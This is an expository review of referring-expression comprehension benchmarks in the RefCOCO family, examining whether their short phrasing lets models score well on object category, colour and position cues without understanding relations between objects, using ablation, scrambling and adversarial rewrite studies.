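# Do referring-expression datasets with simple phrasing teach models relations, or only reward shallow cues?

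## The task, the datasets and the question

Referring expression comprehension (REC) is the task of finding the one object in an image that a phrase describes. For example, a system receives a photograph of a crowd and the phrase "the man in the red hat", and has to mark that man. Many papers call the same task visual grounding. Ordinary object detection works from a fixed list of categories, whereas in REC the phrase can be anything a person might write. Qiao, Deng and Wu (2020), in their survey *Referring Expression Comprehension*, consider the key to the task to be telling the target (the object the phrase refers to) apart from other objects, especially those of the same category. If a photograph shows only one dog, a dog detector is enough to find it. If it shows four, the system has to use the rest of the phrase to tell the target from the other three, which act as distractors.

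*Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes practical uses such as asking a robot for the beer on the top shelf of the fridge, or telling a photo editor to replace the third car behind the fence. Both requests depend on a relation between objects.

Most work on REC trains and tests on three datasets, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, known as the RefCOCO family. All three attach phrases to photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects of 80 categories. The datasets date from 2015 and 2016 and are still the standard test. *Semantic-Spatial Discriminability Enhancement for Generalized Visual Grounding* (Lei and Zhang, 2026) uses them to rank a new model against thirteen earlier ones, and the best systems now get roughly nine items in ten right. The worry is that the phrases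 are mostly short, and that many look solvable from an object's category, colour or position. If so, a high score is poor evidence that a system understands relations, and training on such phrases may do little to teach them.

### Picking a box and drawing one

There are two versions of the test, and their scores are not comparable. In the given-box setting the model receives the true boxes of the objects in the image and only has to pick one. Mao and colleagues wrote this choice as a probability:

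$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in C} p(R \mid S, I), \qquad p(R \mid S, I) = \frac{p(S \mid R, I)\,p(R \mid I)}{\sum_{R' \in C} p(S \mid R', I)\,p(R' \mid I)}$$

Here *I* is the image, *S* the expression and *C* the set of candidate regions. The term *p(S | R, I)* is the chance that someone describing region *R* would write *S*, which Mao and colleagues estimate with a network they trained to write descriptions. The term *p(R | I)* is the chance that someone would describe that region at all, before the expression is known. They set it equal for every region. They thought this was roughly true of their own dataset because of how they had picked the objects, but warned that a real application should not assume it.

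If some kinds of object are targets more often than others, a system can score better by favouring them regardless of the phrase. Yu, Poirson and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*, which introduced RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, noticed that about half of the targets are people. They therefore split the test items into "testA", which has images with several people, and "testB", which has images with several objects of some other kind.

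In free localisation the model gets no boxes and must produce its own. Older systems ran a detector and then ranked the regions it proposed. Many current ones, including multimodal language models (large language models that also take images), output box coordinates directly. The scorer compares the predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An answer counts as correct if IoU exceeds 0.5, and the share of correct answers is the accuracy at IoU 0.5 (Acc@0.5). Some papers call it precision@1 or Precision@0.5.

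The threshold is lenient. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 33 pixels too far to the right, the two share 6,700 pixels and cover 13,300 in total. The ratio is 0.504, so the prediction passes, though it would fail if it were one more pixel off. A model can therefore miss by about a third of the object's width and still pass, so in most scenes Acc@0.5 measures whether the model chose the right object.

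Accuracy with detected boxes also depends on whether the model can find the object at all, which has little to do with language. The best model of Yu and colleagues scored 74.0% on testA of RefCOCO with true boxes and 67.6% with detected ones. On testB, the score fell from 76.6% to 55.2%. The expressions were the same in both runs, and the 21-point drop came from a detector that handled general objects badly. Using true boxes removes this source of error but makes it easier to guess correctly. Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, found that picking a box at random was right 16% of the time on RefCOCO and 19% on RefCOCOg, and that always picking the largest box was right 23% and 20% of the time.

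### Where the phrases came from

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from the ReferItGame, a game for two players. One player sees an image with the target outlined and types a phrase describing it. The other sees the image and the phrase, without the outline, and clicks on the object that seems to fit. If the click is correct, both score points and swap roles. Otherwise, they move on to a new image. Players had reason to type no more than they needed to, and Yu and colleagues counted an average of 3.61 words per phrase in RefCOCO. In one of their sample images, a player identified one of three giraffes as "giraffe on left".

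RefCOCO expressions rely heavily on position. In the roughly 140,000 expressions that Schlangen and colleagues used, "left" occurs 33,000 times and "right" 32,000 times. Their model trains a separate classifier for each word, which judges how well that word fits a candidate region. When the classifiers received only the corners, area, distance from the centre and orientation features, with no appearance features, the model still picked the right box on 55% of RefCOCO items. It managed 44% with appearance features alone and 61% with both.

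RefCOCO+ was meant to close that route. It used the same game but made location words "taboo". According to Yu and colleagues, the aim was to collect descriptions based on appearance, such as "the man in the yellow polka-dotted shirt", which do not depend on the viewer's standpoint and which they thought more interesting for computer vision. The average length hardly changed (3.53 words). For the giraffe, players now wrote "giraffe with lowered head". The ban removed the handiest shallow cue but did nothing to encourage players to describe relations, since a player who may not type "left" will usually mention a colour, a garment or a posture instead.

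RefCOCOg was collected differently. Mao and colleagues, a team at Google and several universities, selected objects that filled at least 5% of the image and shared it with one to three others of the same type. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to describe each object. Other workers clicked on the object they thought the text meant, and descriptions that led to a wrong click were redone, for up to three rounds. The RefCOCO game rewarded brevity under time pressure, whereas these writers had no live partner or time limit and were asked for rich and natural descriptions. The descriptions averaged 8.43 words and were often full sentences. Schlangen and colleagues found many of them closer to "mini-captions" than to expressions that efficiently single out one object from the alternatives.

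RefCOCO players described an apple in one COCO photograph as "bottom left apple", or just "bottom left". The RefCOCOg writers also put it in the bottom-left corner, but added that it is green, under the lemon, and to the left of the orange. Their description includes two relations to other objects, but a human partner had been able to find the same apple from "bottom left apple" alone.

### The datasets in numbers

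The table gives the size and make-up of the three datasets. The sizes and lengths for RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from Yu and colleagues. Those for RefCOCOg come from *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding* (2025), which describes the version now in common use. The distractor and negation counts come from *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and cover only the validation and test items.

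| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | two-player game | two-player game, location words banned | written alone, checked afterwards |
| Images | 19,994 | 19,992 | 25,799 |
| Objects described | 50,000 | 49,856 | 49,822 |
| Expressions | 142,209 | 141,564 | 95,010 |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Same-category distractors per image, target excluded | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.64 |
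| Expressions with an explicit negation | 0.99% | 3.36% | 1.41% |

Other sources give different figures. For RefCOCOg, Mao and colleagues report 104,560 expressions for 54,822 objects, while Yu and colleagues, and Lei and Zhang ten years later, give 85,474 expressions. The smaller number looks like the size of the training portion. Mao and colleagues set aside 5,000 objects for testing and 5,000 for validation, which left 44,822 for training. They collected 1.91 expressions per object, which would give about 85,600 for the training objects. The version in common use has 49,822 objects, which is the full set less the 5,000 test objects that Google had not released when Yu and colleagues wrote. It also divides the photographs differently. The original split assigned objects at random, so one photograph could supply both training and test items.

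Distractor counts vary for a simpler reason, which is that only some of them include the target. *Cops-Ref* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes it and lists 4.9 same-category candidates per expression for RefCOCO and 2.6 for RefCOCOg, about one more than the table in each case. The table's figures must leave it out, because every RefCOCOg image has at least two objects of the target's type and an average that counted the target could not be as low as 1.64.

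The averages also make RefCOCO look harder than it is. Its images have no upper limit on objects of one type, so a few crowded scenes raise the mean, and Dong and colleagues note that most items across the RefCOCO family have a single distractor. In RefCOCOg, where the limit is four objects of a type, a system that understood only the category word and guessed among the candidates would be right about 40% of the time if it were given the boxes. One more usable clue, such as a colour, will often be enough to identify the object.

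Negation is rare in all the datasets. The table includes it because a phrase like "the dog not wearing a collar" mentions a property of the wrong dog, so a system that only matches words to regions can pick that dog. But ignoring "not" could cause errors on at most 1% of RefCOCO items and little more than 3% of RefCOCO+ items.

### Mentioned relations and needed relations

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, one of them brown and beside a chair, and the expression is "the brown dog beside the chair". If the other dog is white, "brown dog" already identifies the target, so a system can ignore "beside the chair" and still choose correctly. The expression then mentions a relation without testing it. If both dogs are brown, the system needs the relation to tell them apart.

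In general, if an expression is treated as a list of conditions, the relation is needed when at least one object in the image besides the target meets all the other conditions, and unnecessary otherwise. The expression is the same for both photographs of the dogs, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the relation is needed.

When an expression requires a relation, a system that ignores it can still be right by chance. With two brown dogs it guesses correctly half the time, so the baseline for no understanding on such items is 50%. If the second brown dog is across the room, a system can also succeed by picking whichever dog is nearest to a chair, without understanding the word "beside". Testing that word would require a photograph with the other brown dog *under* the chair or *on* it. Testing whether the system knows which noun is the target would require swapping the nouns, as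 in "the chair beside the brown dog". In a similar pair from Mao and colleagues, "a dark horse carrying a woman" refers to the horse, and "a woman on the dark horse" refers to the woman. Their model got both right, and they expected methods that merely average the words to fail. Such pairs cannot be common in the dataset, though, since scrambling the words of RefCOCOg expressions often leaves accuracy largely intact, a 2020 finding that Dong and colleagues cite.

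The collection rules make redundant relations likely. Both procedures kept a phrase if a second person could find the object with it, and neither checked whether a shorter phrase would have worked. The problem is most extreme in RefCOCOg, which has the longest expressions and the fewest distractors. Dong and colleagues call the result a "grounding shortcut", in which the system rules out the distractors by matching a few descriptors and doesn't need the rest of the text. They point out that long expressions can therefore be easier than short ones, which weakens the case for using length as a proxy for difficulty.

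### How often the phrases mention a second object

No paper from the founding years counts the expressions that need a relation to identify the target. Two papers give a rough count of those that mention a relation, because their models could not handle relations and such expressions had to be removed. Schlangen and colleagues removed every expression that contained a phrase such as "left of" or "behind", because a word like "blue" in "next to the woman with the blue shirt" does not describe the target. This left 95% of the RefCOCO training expressions and 82% of those in RefCOCOg. Moro, Black and Kennington (2019), in *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics*, repeated this on RefCOCO and kept 106,336 of 120,266 training expressions and 9,304 of 9,914 test expressions. In both papers, about 6% of the test expressions contain a relational phrase. The training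 figures differ, at 5% for Schlangen and colleagues and nearly 12% for Moro and colleagues, although the later paper says it followed the earlier procedure. Neither paper explains the difference.

These are counts of strings from a crude list. The list Moro and colleagues print has thirteen entries, among them "above", "between", "next to" and "front of". It includes "not", which is a negation, and "middle of", which may refer to the middle of the picture. It lacks "on", "with", "holding" and "beside", so "the brown dog beside the chair" would count as an expression without a relation. Schlangen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give "child sitting on womans lap" as an example that was missed. The true share of expressions that mention a second object is therefore probably higher than 6% in RefCOCO and 18% in RefCOCOg, but the share in which the relation is needed could still be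 lower than these figures.

The same experiments suggest that the scores depend little on relations. The word-by-word model of Schlangen and colleagues cannot represent one object's relation to another. It multiplies the scores that each word gives a region and picks the region with the highest product. On RefCOCO it reached 61%, against 70% for the much heavier neural network of Mao and colleagues, though on a different split of the data. Removing the relational expressions from the test raised its accuracy only to 63%. On RefCOCOg it reached 43% with the relational expressions and 45% without them, while the network reached 61%. These rounded figures imply that the model was right on about a third of the relational RefCOCOg expressions, which is worse than on the others but well above the 19% expected from random picking.

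Moro and colleagues then built a version that treats relational phrases as links between two regions. On the full RefCOCO test it scored 63%, against 62% for the plain word-by-word model. The difference was statistically significant, but it could hardly have been large, since handling relational phrases perfectly can add at most six points if only 6% of the items contain one.

The early neural models show a similar pattern, with more room for doubt. Yu and colleagues varied how much of the scene a model received around each candidate. With no surrounding context, it scored 63.9% on testA of RefCOCO and 66.3% on testB. Adding features of the whole image made it slightly worse. A wider crop around the object added two to three points on RefCOCO and less than half a point on RefCOCO+. Comparing the candidate with other objects of its own category helped most, and comparing it with objects of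 different categories helped less. Related objects, such as the chair beside the dog, usually belong to a different category, so one would expect this result if most phrases could be resolved by comparing objects of the same category. But the features were coarse, because the model averaged the differences over all the comparison objects. The same scores could also mean that the network was unable to use the chair even when the phrase required it.

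### Measuring and teaching

Critics of the RefCOCO family often conflate two claims. One is that the benchmark does not measure relational understanding, because a system that lacks it can score high. The other is that training on the data does not produce relational understanding. Chen and colleagues, for instance, complain that the expressions are "simple and short" and that the images contain too few competing objects. This is a criticism of the benchmark as a test, and it would take a further argument to show that training on the data fails to teach relations.

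RefCOCO's training data could teach relations without the benchmark showing it. Moro and colleagues count almost 14,000 training expressions that contain one of the listed relational phrases. A network might learn a good deal from these, yet its test score would barely move, since so few test items depend on the skill. But it may well learn little about relations. Training and test items come from the same players and the same rules, so colour and position may be enough to find most training targets too. The network would then have few errors left from which to learn relations.

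Dong and colleagues built a new test, Ref-Adv 2026, from expressions with little redundancy and images containing objects similar to the target. They report that multimodal language models scoring over 90% on the RefCOCO family do markedly worse on it. This is good evidence for the claim about what these datasets measure, since the old scores failed to predict the new ones, but weak evidence about what they teach. The models learned from enormous mixtures of images and text, of which the RefCOCO family is at most a small part, so a model's success or failure on a relation need not be due to those datasets.

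Testing whether a dataset teaches relations requires training the same model on RefCOCO and on other data, then comparing the results on items where the relation is needed. Chen and colleagues ran an early experiment close to this design. They tested a model trained on RefCOCO on their own dataset of longer expressions, which a program had composed from annotated relations. It did far worse than the same model trained on the new data, and they concluded that the reasoning ability gained from RefCOCO was insufficient. But the new dataset also has 508 object categories where RefCOCO has 80, and its wording follows templates that the people who wrote RefCOCO's expressions didn't use. A model could fail on it because it never learned relations or because it had never seen many of the nouns.

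## Removing or scrambling the expression

If a model can solve most RefCOCOg items without understanding relations, it should lose little accuracy when the words for those relations are removed. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) tried this on two of the best systems of the time. They scrambled or deleted parts of every expression, trained each system from scratch on the altered text, and tested it on text altered the same way.

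Both systems had a component built specifically for relations. CMN (Compositional Modular Networks), which Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Relationships in Referential Expressions with Compositional Modular Networks* (2016), splits an expression into a subject, a relation and an object. For "the woman holding a grey umbrella", these should be the woman, the holding and the umbrella. CMN learns the split by giving each word three weights, one for each part. It then scores every pair of boxes:

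$$s(b_i, b_j) = f_{loc}(b_i, q_{subj}) + f_{loc}(b_j, q_{obj}) + f_{rel}(b_i, b_j, q_{rel})$$

The terms *q* are the three parts of the expression. The module *f_loc* scores how well a box fits a noun phrase, and *f_rel* scores how well two boxes fit the relation, using only their positions and sizes. CMN selects box *b_i* from the highest-scoring pair. The training data mark only the target, so CMN must infer which box contains the umbrella.

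Nagaraja, Morariu and Davis designed the other system, CNN+LSTM-MIL, in *Modeling Context Between Objects for Referring Expression Understanding* (2016). Like the model of Mao and colleagues, it estimates how likely someone would be to write the expression about a given region. But it pairs that region with a second one, either another object or the whole image, and combines the estimates over many such pairs.

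Cirik and colleagues ran all their experiments on RefCOCOg in the given-box setting, with all the annotated objects in a photograph as candidates. They used Nagaraja and colleagues' split, which has 9,602 test expressions and no photographs shared between training and test.

| Input in training and testing | CMN | CNN+LSTM-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Full expression | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
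| All words, in random order | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Adjectives only | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| No expression | 41.1% | not run |
| Random choice of box | 20.4% | 20.4% |

Without verbs and prepositions, CMN lost 1.8 points, or about 170 of the 9,602 expressions. That is a small loss for a system promoted for modeling relations, and not much bigger than the spread between published scores for CMN on normal text, which run from 69.3% to 70.5%, partly on different splits. With the words shuffled, CMN lost 3.0 points and CNN+LSTM-MIL lost 5.4. Cirik and colleagues did not retune either system for the altered text, so if anything the drops are slightly too large. They concluded that neither system depends strongly on an expression's syntax, and that the systems' advantage may not come from how they model relations.

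### No expression at all

The image-only version of CMN, which got the boxes but no text, picked the target 41.1% of the time, twice the rate of random choice. The target was among its top two choices 73.1% of the time (40.3% for random choice) and among its top three 88.5% of the time (55.7%). Cirik and colleagues point out that 73.1% is higher than the full system's 70.5%, but the full system's figure is for a single guess. With two guesses, it gets 92.6%.

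Cirik and colleagues trace the bias in which types of object become targets to a rule set by Mao and colleagues. A target had to share its photograph with others of its type, so types that rarely appear in groups rarely became targets. Of the 90 COCO categories that Cirik and colleagues counted (Mao and colleagues count 80), 43 were targets less than 1% of the times they appeared. Cirik and colleagues don't mention that targets also had to meet a minimum size, which a model could exploit by ignoring small boxes.

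The image-only CMN's 41.1% is fairly close to the maximum for a model that sees no text, which is about 50%. The test set has 2,600 photographs, with about 3.7 expressions per photograph and about two per object, so a typical photograph has about two described objects. A model that sees no text must give the same answer to every expression about a photograph, so it can be right only about half the time even if it always picks a described object. By this estimate, the image-only CMN picked a described object in roughly four photographs out of five. The image alone is therefore usually enough to find an object that annotators described, but not to tell which one a particular expression refers to.

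### The two sieves

Cirik and colleagues then tested how well a deliberately crude system could perform. They called it Neural Sieves because each of its two steps discards candidates.

Sieve I is another image-only model, much simpler than CMN. A single layer scores each box from its appearance, position and size. The target was its top choice 40.1% of the time, in its top two 71.2% and in its top three 86.6%. The paper's abstract reports the 71.2% figure, which people sometimes confuse with the image-only CMN's 73.1%.

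The paper illustrates Sieve I with a photograph in which the sieve discards a backpack and a bench because there is only one of each. But the layer scores each box separately, so it has no direct way to count backpacks. It can instead learn that backpacks are rarely targets, or that tiny boxes never are. A model that could count would probably find more of the bias, so the 40.1% is best read as a lower bound.

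Sieve II reads the expression, but it is trained only to predict whether the object in each box belongs to the same category as the target. If the target is a suitcase in a photograph with suitcases, a backpack and a bench, it should keep all the suitcases. With both sieves, the target was the top choice 48.8% of the time, in the top two 84.2% of the time and in the top three 95.3% of the time.

The 84.2% sounds damning, but most of it is arithmetic. Suppose a system always knows the category and guesses among the objects of that category. If *p₂*, *p₃* and *p₄* are the shares of items with two, three and four such objects, then

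$$P(\text{target in top two}) = p_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_4$$

The average number of same-category objects in RefCOCOg is 2.64, counting the target. Guessing two of them at random would include the target between 79% and 84% of the time, depending on how often there are two, three or four to choose from. So the category word and the limit of four objects per type are enough to produce a top-two score in the eighties. The top-one score is more informative. The sieves got 48.8%, against roughly 40% for guessing within the category. The difference presumably comes from size, position and other regularities in which objects became targets.

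### What the altered text still gave away

The full CMN scores 70.5% on RefCOCOg, almost 22 points above the sieves' 48.8%, so language beyond the category word matters a good deal. CMN reached 58.5% even when given only adjectives, with no noun to name the category. Colours and similar attributes explain much of this, but the filter also keeps some position words, since "left" in "the man on the left" can be tagged as a noun or an adjective. None of this requires a relation between two objects, but it is more than the abstract's "shallow correlations" might suggest.

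The nouns-and-adjectives test is also weaker evidence about relations than it first appears, because deleting the verbs and prepositions leaves the related object in the phrase. "The cup on the table" becomes "cup table", so a model can look for a cup near a table, and in most photographs that cup is the one on the table. The two nouns also often predict the deleted relation. Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, measured this in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with hand-made scene graphs (lists of objects, attributes and relations). If you know only the two object labels, the most common relation for that pair is correct 70% of the time, and the correct relation is among the five most common 97% of the time.

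The remaining words also keep their order. In English the target usually comes first, so "cup table" and "table cup" still point to different objects. This may explain why both systems did better with only nouns and adjectives in their original order than with all the words shuffled. Cirik and colleagues did not try shuffling the nouns and adjectives, which would have removed both the relation words and the clue to which noun is the target.

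In *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (2020), people found the target in 83.7% of RefCOCOg test items with the words in random order. A small drop in a model's accuracy on shuffled text may therefore mean only that the items can be solved without word order.

### Did the systems use relations on normal text?

Other experiments on the same two systems get at this more directly, because they leave the expressions alone.

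Hu and colleagues compared CMN with a version that scores each box by itself and has no relation module. The simpler version got 66.5% on RefCOCOg and the full one 69.3%. They also made a synthetic dataset of 30,000 images with coloured shapes on a five-by-five grid and expressions such as "the green square right of a red circle". Several shapes in each image matched the subject, so the relation was always needed to identify the target. On this dataset the simpler version got 46.27% and the full one 99.99%, again with only the target marked in training. Shapes on a grid are far easier to recognise than objects in photographs, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence about real scenes. But CMN could learn relations from data that required them, which suggests that its small gain on RefCOCOg is due more to the data than to the design.

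Nagaraja and colleagues tried something similar at test time, giving their system the whole image as context but no other objects. On RefCOCOg, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 65.9% with one training method and to 67.9% with another. On testA of RefCOCO, where the expressions are short descriptions of people, accuracy rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.2%.

In a companion paper, *Using Syntax to Ground Referring Expressions in Natural Images*, Cirik, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Morency (2018) checked whether such systems find the related object at all. One annotator went through 2,400 RefCOCOg expressions, marked the related objects that had a box, and found at least one for 1,023 expressions (43%). This is far more than the 18% that Schlangen and colleagues got by searching for a list of relational phrases, even though it leaves out related objects without a box. So RefCOCOg writers often mention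 a second object, whether or not it is needed to identify the target.

CMN found the related object in 11.1% of these cases, although it found the target 69.7% of the time. For CNN+LSTM-MIL, the figures were 15.0% and 67.3%. A box picked at random is the target about 20% of the time across the dataset. CMN's "object" slot therefore seems to have learned something other than finding the related object. It might have been comparing the target with other objects of the same kind, though the paper doesn't test this.

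The paper's own system, GroundNet, follows a grammatical parse of the sentence and grounds each noun phrase in turn. It found the related object 60.6% of the time and the target 65.7% of the time. When its modules could read the whole expression instead of only their own phrase, target accuracy rose to 68.9%, but related-object accuracy fell to 10.6%. Locating the related object therefore earns a system no credit on this benchmark and may even lower its score.

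These results don't show that the systems ignore relations. A box drawn around a woman who is holding an umbrella often includes part of the umbrella, so a system can match "holding a grey umbrella" to that box without looking for the umbrella separately. This method works well for some relations, though it would fail for "the woman to the left of the umbrella".

### Retraining and altering only the test

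An altered-input experiment can retrain a model on the altered text or test an already trained model on it, and the two methods answer different questions. Cirik and colleagues retrained. Their model saw only scrambled expressions in training and reached 67.5%, so scrambled expressions contain enough information for that score. This is a finding about the dataset. The CMN trained on normal expressions has different weights, and it may rely heavily on word order even though a model can reach 67.5% without it.

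The alternative is to train normally and alter only the test input, as Dong and colleagues did with current models when they replaced each expression with "the one". This tests the model people actually use. But scrambled or missing text is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input as much as from the lost information. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) makes both points about language tasks in general, and proposes swapping in a real input from another example instead of deleting anything. If the answer doesn't change when it should, the model was not using the part that was swapped.

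A model that could ignore part of its input may still use it. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). Models that see only the hypothesis do surprisingly well. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained such a model, which scored 70% on a standard dataset, against 91% for a model that saw both sentences. They then took examples that a hypothesis-only or a simple word-counting model had solved and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct answer changed. A model trained normally on the same flawed data got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth. So it had learned to use the premise even though it could often have done without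 it.

Elazar and colleagues found more mixed results with their swaps. Across ten datasets, whether models relied on the shortcut depended mainly on the data. The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is therefore too optimistic as a general rule, and only testing can show whether models rely on the shortcut in RefCOCOg.

RefCOCOg practically contains the swap test for whole expressions, because most of its photographs come with expressions for about two objects. A model that ignored the text could not get much beyond 50%, so CMN's 70.5% shows that it used the expression. An equivalent test for relations would change only "beside" to "under" and check whether the model picks a different dog. Neither Cirik and colleagues' experiments nor the dataset includes such pairs, except by accident.

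### Similar tests since 2018

Later researchers have mostly repeated these baselines on other data. For example, Chen and colleagues ran shuffling and masking tests on Cops-Ref. The results vary a lot with the type of images and whether the model is given the bounding boxes.

The image-only result in particular depends on the given-box setting. In *Zero-Shot Grounding of Objects from Natural Language Queries* (2019), a model that had to produce its own box scored very low on every dataset when retrained without the query. One of these datasets was ReferIt, which comes from the same kind of game as RefCOCO but uses different photographs. When the model was given the query but no image, it learned to always put a box in the centre, which was correct 25% to 30% of the time on ReferIt and Flickr30k. So free localisation has some bias too, but it is a bias towards the centre of the image.

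The photographs in *RefCrowd* (2022) show many people, so the category word "man" rules out few candidates. A model trained without expressions did better than random choice (5.1% on the test set), but adding the subject of the expression barely helped, and the full system got 57.5%. This is consistent with the sieves having worked on RefCOCOg because few candidates remained once the category was known.

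*RREx-BoT* (2023) comes closest to repeating the word-deletion test. It uses REVERIE, where a system has to go to a room in a building and find an object there. The retrained model found the object in 43.75% of cases with the full text, 39.28% with only adjectives and nouns, and 34.62% with only nouns. Keeping only adjectives and nouns lowered its score by about a tenth, whereas CMN's score fell by less than a thirtieth. But REVERIE instructions also describe which room to go to, so the larger drop may not come from losing information about relations between objects.

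*Variational Context* (2019) reports a result on the RefCOCO family that points the other way from Cirik and colleagues', at least for RefCOCOg. In the study's unsupervised setting, where training doesn't show which box is the target, averaging the word vectors worked better than weighting words by their role, except on RefCOCOg, where it worked worse. The researchers attribute this to RefCOCOg's longer expressions. Weak supervision makes it hard to learn any use of language structure, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison, but it fits with the idea that RefCOCOg has some structure worth learning and the datasets with shorter expressions have very little.

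A low image-only score would not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows, with synthetic and real language data, that a dataset can have trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees the full input. The shortcut that matters most for relations is of this kind. A model that finds "the brown dog beside the chair" by looking for a brown dog ignores the relation but still needs both the photograph and the text, so no baseline that withholds one of them entirely can detect the shortcut.

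## Sorting test items by whether word order matters, and rewriting them

Scrambling or withholding the text gives one score for a whole dataset, but it doesn't show which items a model can solve with a shortcut. For *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (Akula et al., 2020), people labeled every RefCOCOg test item by whether it depends on word order. The team then had people rewrite the order-dependent items, using mostly the same words to refer to a different object.

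### Five workers and a scrambled expression

Each of the 9,602 test expressions went to five workers on Mechanical Turk with its words in random order. The workers saw the photograph with a box around every annotated object, 8.2 boxes on average, and picked the object they thought the expression referred to. The 8,034 items (83.7% of the test set) that at least three of the five workers got right form a set called Ref-Easy. The other 1,568 (16.3%) form Ref-Hard.

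"The larger of two giraffes" is an easy item, since the scrambled version, "giraffes of the two larger," still leads to the bigger giraffe. When a hard item like "the blue bike behind the red car" is scrambled, the reader can't tell whether the writer meant the bike or the car.

The 83.7% is the share of items that a majority solved, which differs from how often people were right. If every worker has the same chance *p* of picking the target, at least three of five succeed with probability

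$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At *p* = 0.5, an item has a 50% chance of landing in Ref-Easy, so one that leaves two equally plausible objects can get there by luck. At *p* = 0.7 the chance is 83.7%, which happens to be the reported share. Workers can't have had the same chance on every item, because some expressions are a single word ("Bus"), which can't be scrambled. But Ref-Easy probably contains a fair number of lucky guesses, and Ref-Hard some items that people would miss in any word order. The paper doesn't report individual workers' accuracy, so the size of either group is unknown.

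### Putting the words back in order

A bigger problem with reading the 83.7% as the share of items that don't test relations is that people can unscramble a sentence. Suppose a photograph shows two cups, one on a table and one on a shelf, and a worker reads "table cup the on the". Tables don't stand on cups, so the worker reconstructs "the cup on the table" and uses the relation to choose between the cups. The item counts as easy even though solving it requires the relation.

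Work on language alone suggests that this kind of repair is often possible. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) describes a model trained to restore word order on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each scrambled in six ways. It recovered the order 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun can do the throwing, but only 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John". Sentences of the second kind are less common, according to *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022). In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), random reordering lowered scores on nearly all the language-understanding tasks in a standard suite, but most of the loss disappeared when a language model first guessed the most likely order.

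*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) cites a brain-imaging study in which people's language areas responded to shuffled sentences much as they did to normal ones. That study kept related words close together, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers saw words in fully random order. But the workers also had the photograph, so they could rule out any ordering that didn't match the scene.

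An item can therefore depend on word order without depending on a relation, or the reverse. The examples in this table are invented.

| | People can do without the word order | People need the word order |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation needed** | "the cup on the table", with a second cup on a shelf | "the boy behind the girl", with two boys and two girls |
| **Relation only mentioned** | "the old man holding an umbrella", with the only other man young | "the blue bike behind the red car", with one bike and one car |

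Ref-Hard collects items from the right-hand column, but a test of relations would need items from the top row. In the bottom-right cell, a system only has to work out that the bike is the target and the car the related object, and can then ignore "behind". The 83.7% figure therefore shows that most RefCOCOg items can be resolved without word order, but the share that needs a relation could be larger or smaller than 16.3%.

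### The same words for a different target

Ref-Hard keeps the original expressions and targets, so a model might still solve its items by relying on patterns in the dataset, such as which kinds of object annotators tended to describe. To prevent this, the team built a third set, Ref-Adv. Citing the year distinguishes it from a different test set that Dong and colleagues gave the same name in 2026.

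For each hard item, the team took the objects that workers had most often confused with the target when the words were scrambled. Three workers then wrote a new expression for each of these objects, keeping at least three nouns or adjectives from the original. Three more workers tried to find the object from the new text, and the team kept the item if two succeeded. Ref-Adv 2020 has 3,704 expressions for 976 photographs. The expressions average 11.4 words, compared with 10.2 in Ref-Hard and 8.0 in Ref-Easy.

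In one photograph, "A green couch across from a white couch" became "A white couch across from a green couch". In another, "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree" became "The giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree". A system that ignores word order when matching words to regions has nearly the same evidence for both versions, so it will tend to pick the same object for both and get one wrong.

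The couch pair tests whether the system can identify the target couch, and "across from" is unnecessary if there is only one couch of each colour. The giraffe pair tests negation. The bike item was rewritten as "The red car behind the blue bike", but the original and the rewrite can't both be true of the same two vehicles seen from the same viewpoint. If the rewrite does describe the same car, the workers who validated it must have found the car by the noun and not by the relation.

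Rewriting barely changed the mix of target categories. People are 20.9% of the targets in Ref-Hard and 21.0% in Ref-Adv 2020, furniture is 19.7% and 19.8%, and the other ten categories each change by less than 0.2 points. Most rewrites probably stay within a category, as the couches and giraffes do, although one of the paper's examples changes the target from a chair with a purse to the purse. Ref-Easy differs more, with people making up 37.3% of its targets, so a gap between Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard could partly reflect which objects the photographs show.

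As a check, the team took 100 items from each set and showed each one, in its proper word order, to three workers. At least two of the three found the target on 98% of the easy items, 95% of the hard ones and 96% of the rewritten ones. The samples are too small to distinguish these figures. The 96% is also unsurprising, because every rewritten item had already passed the same two-out-of-three test with other workers.

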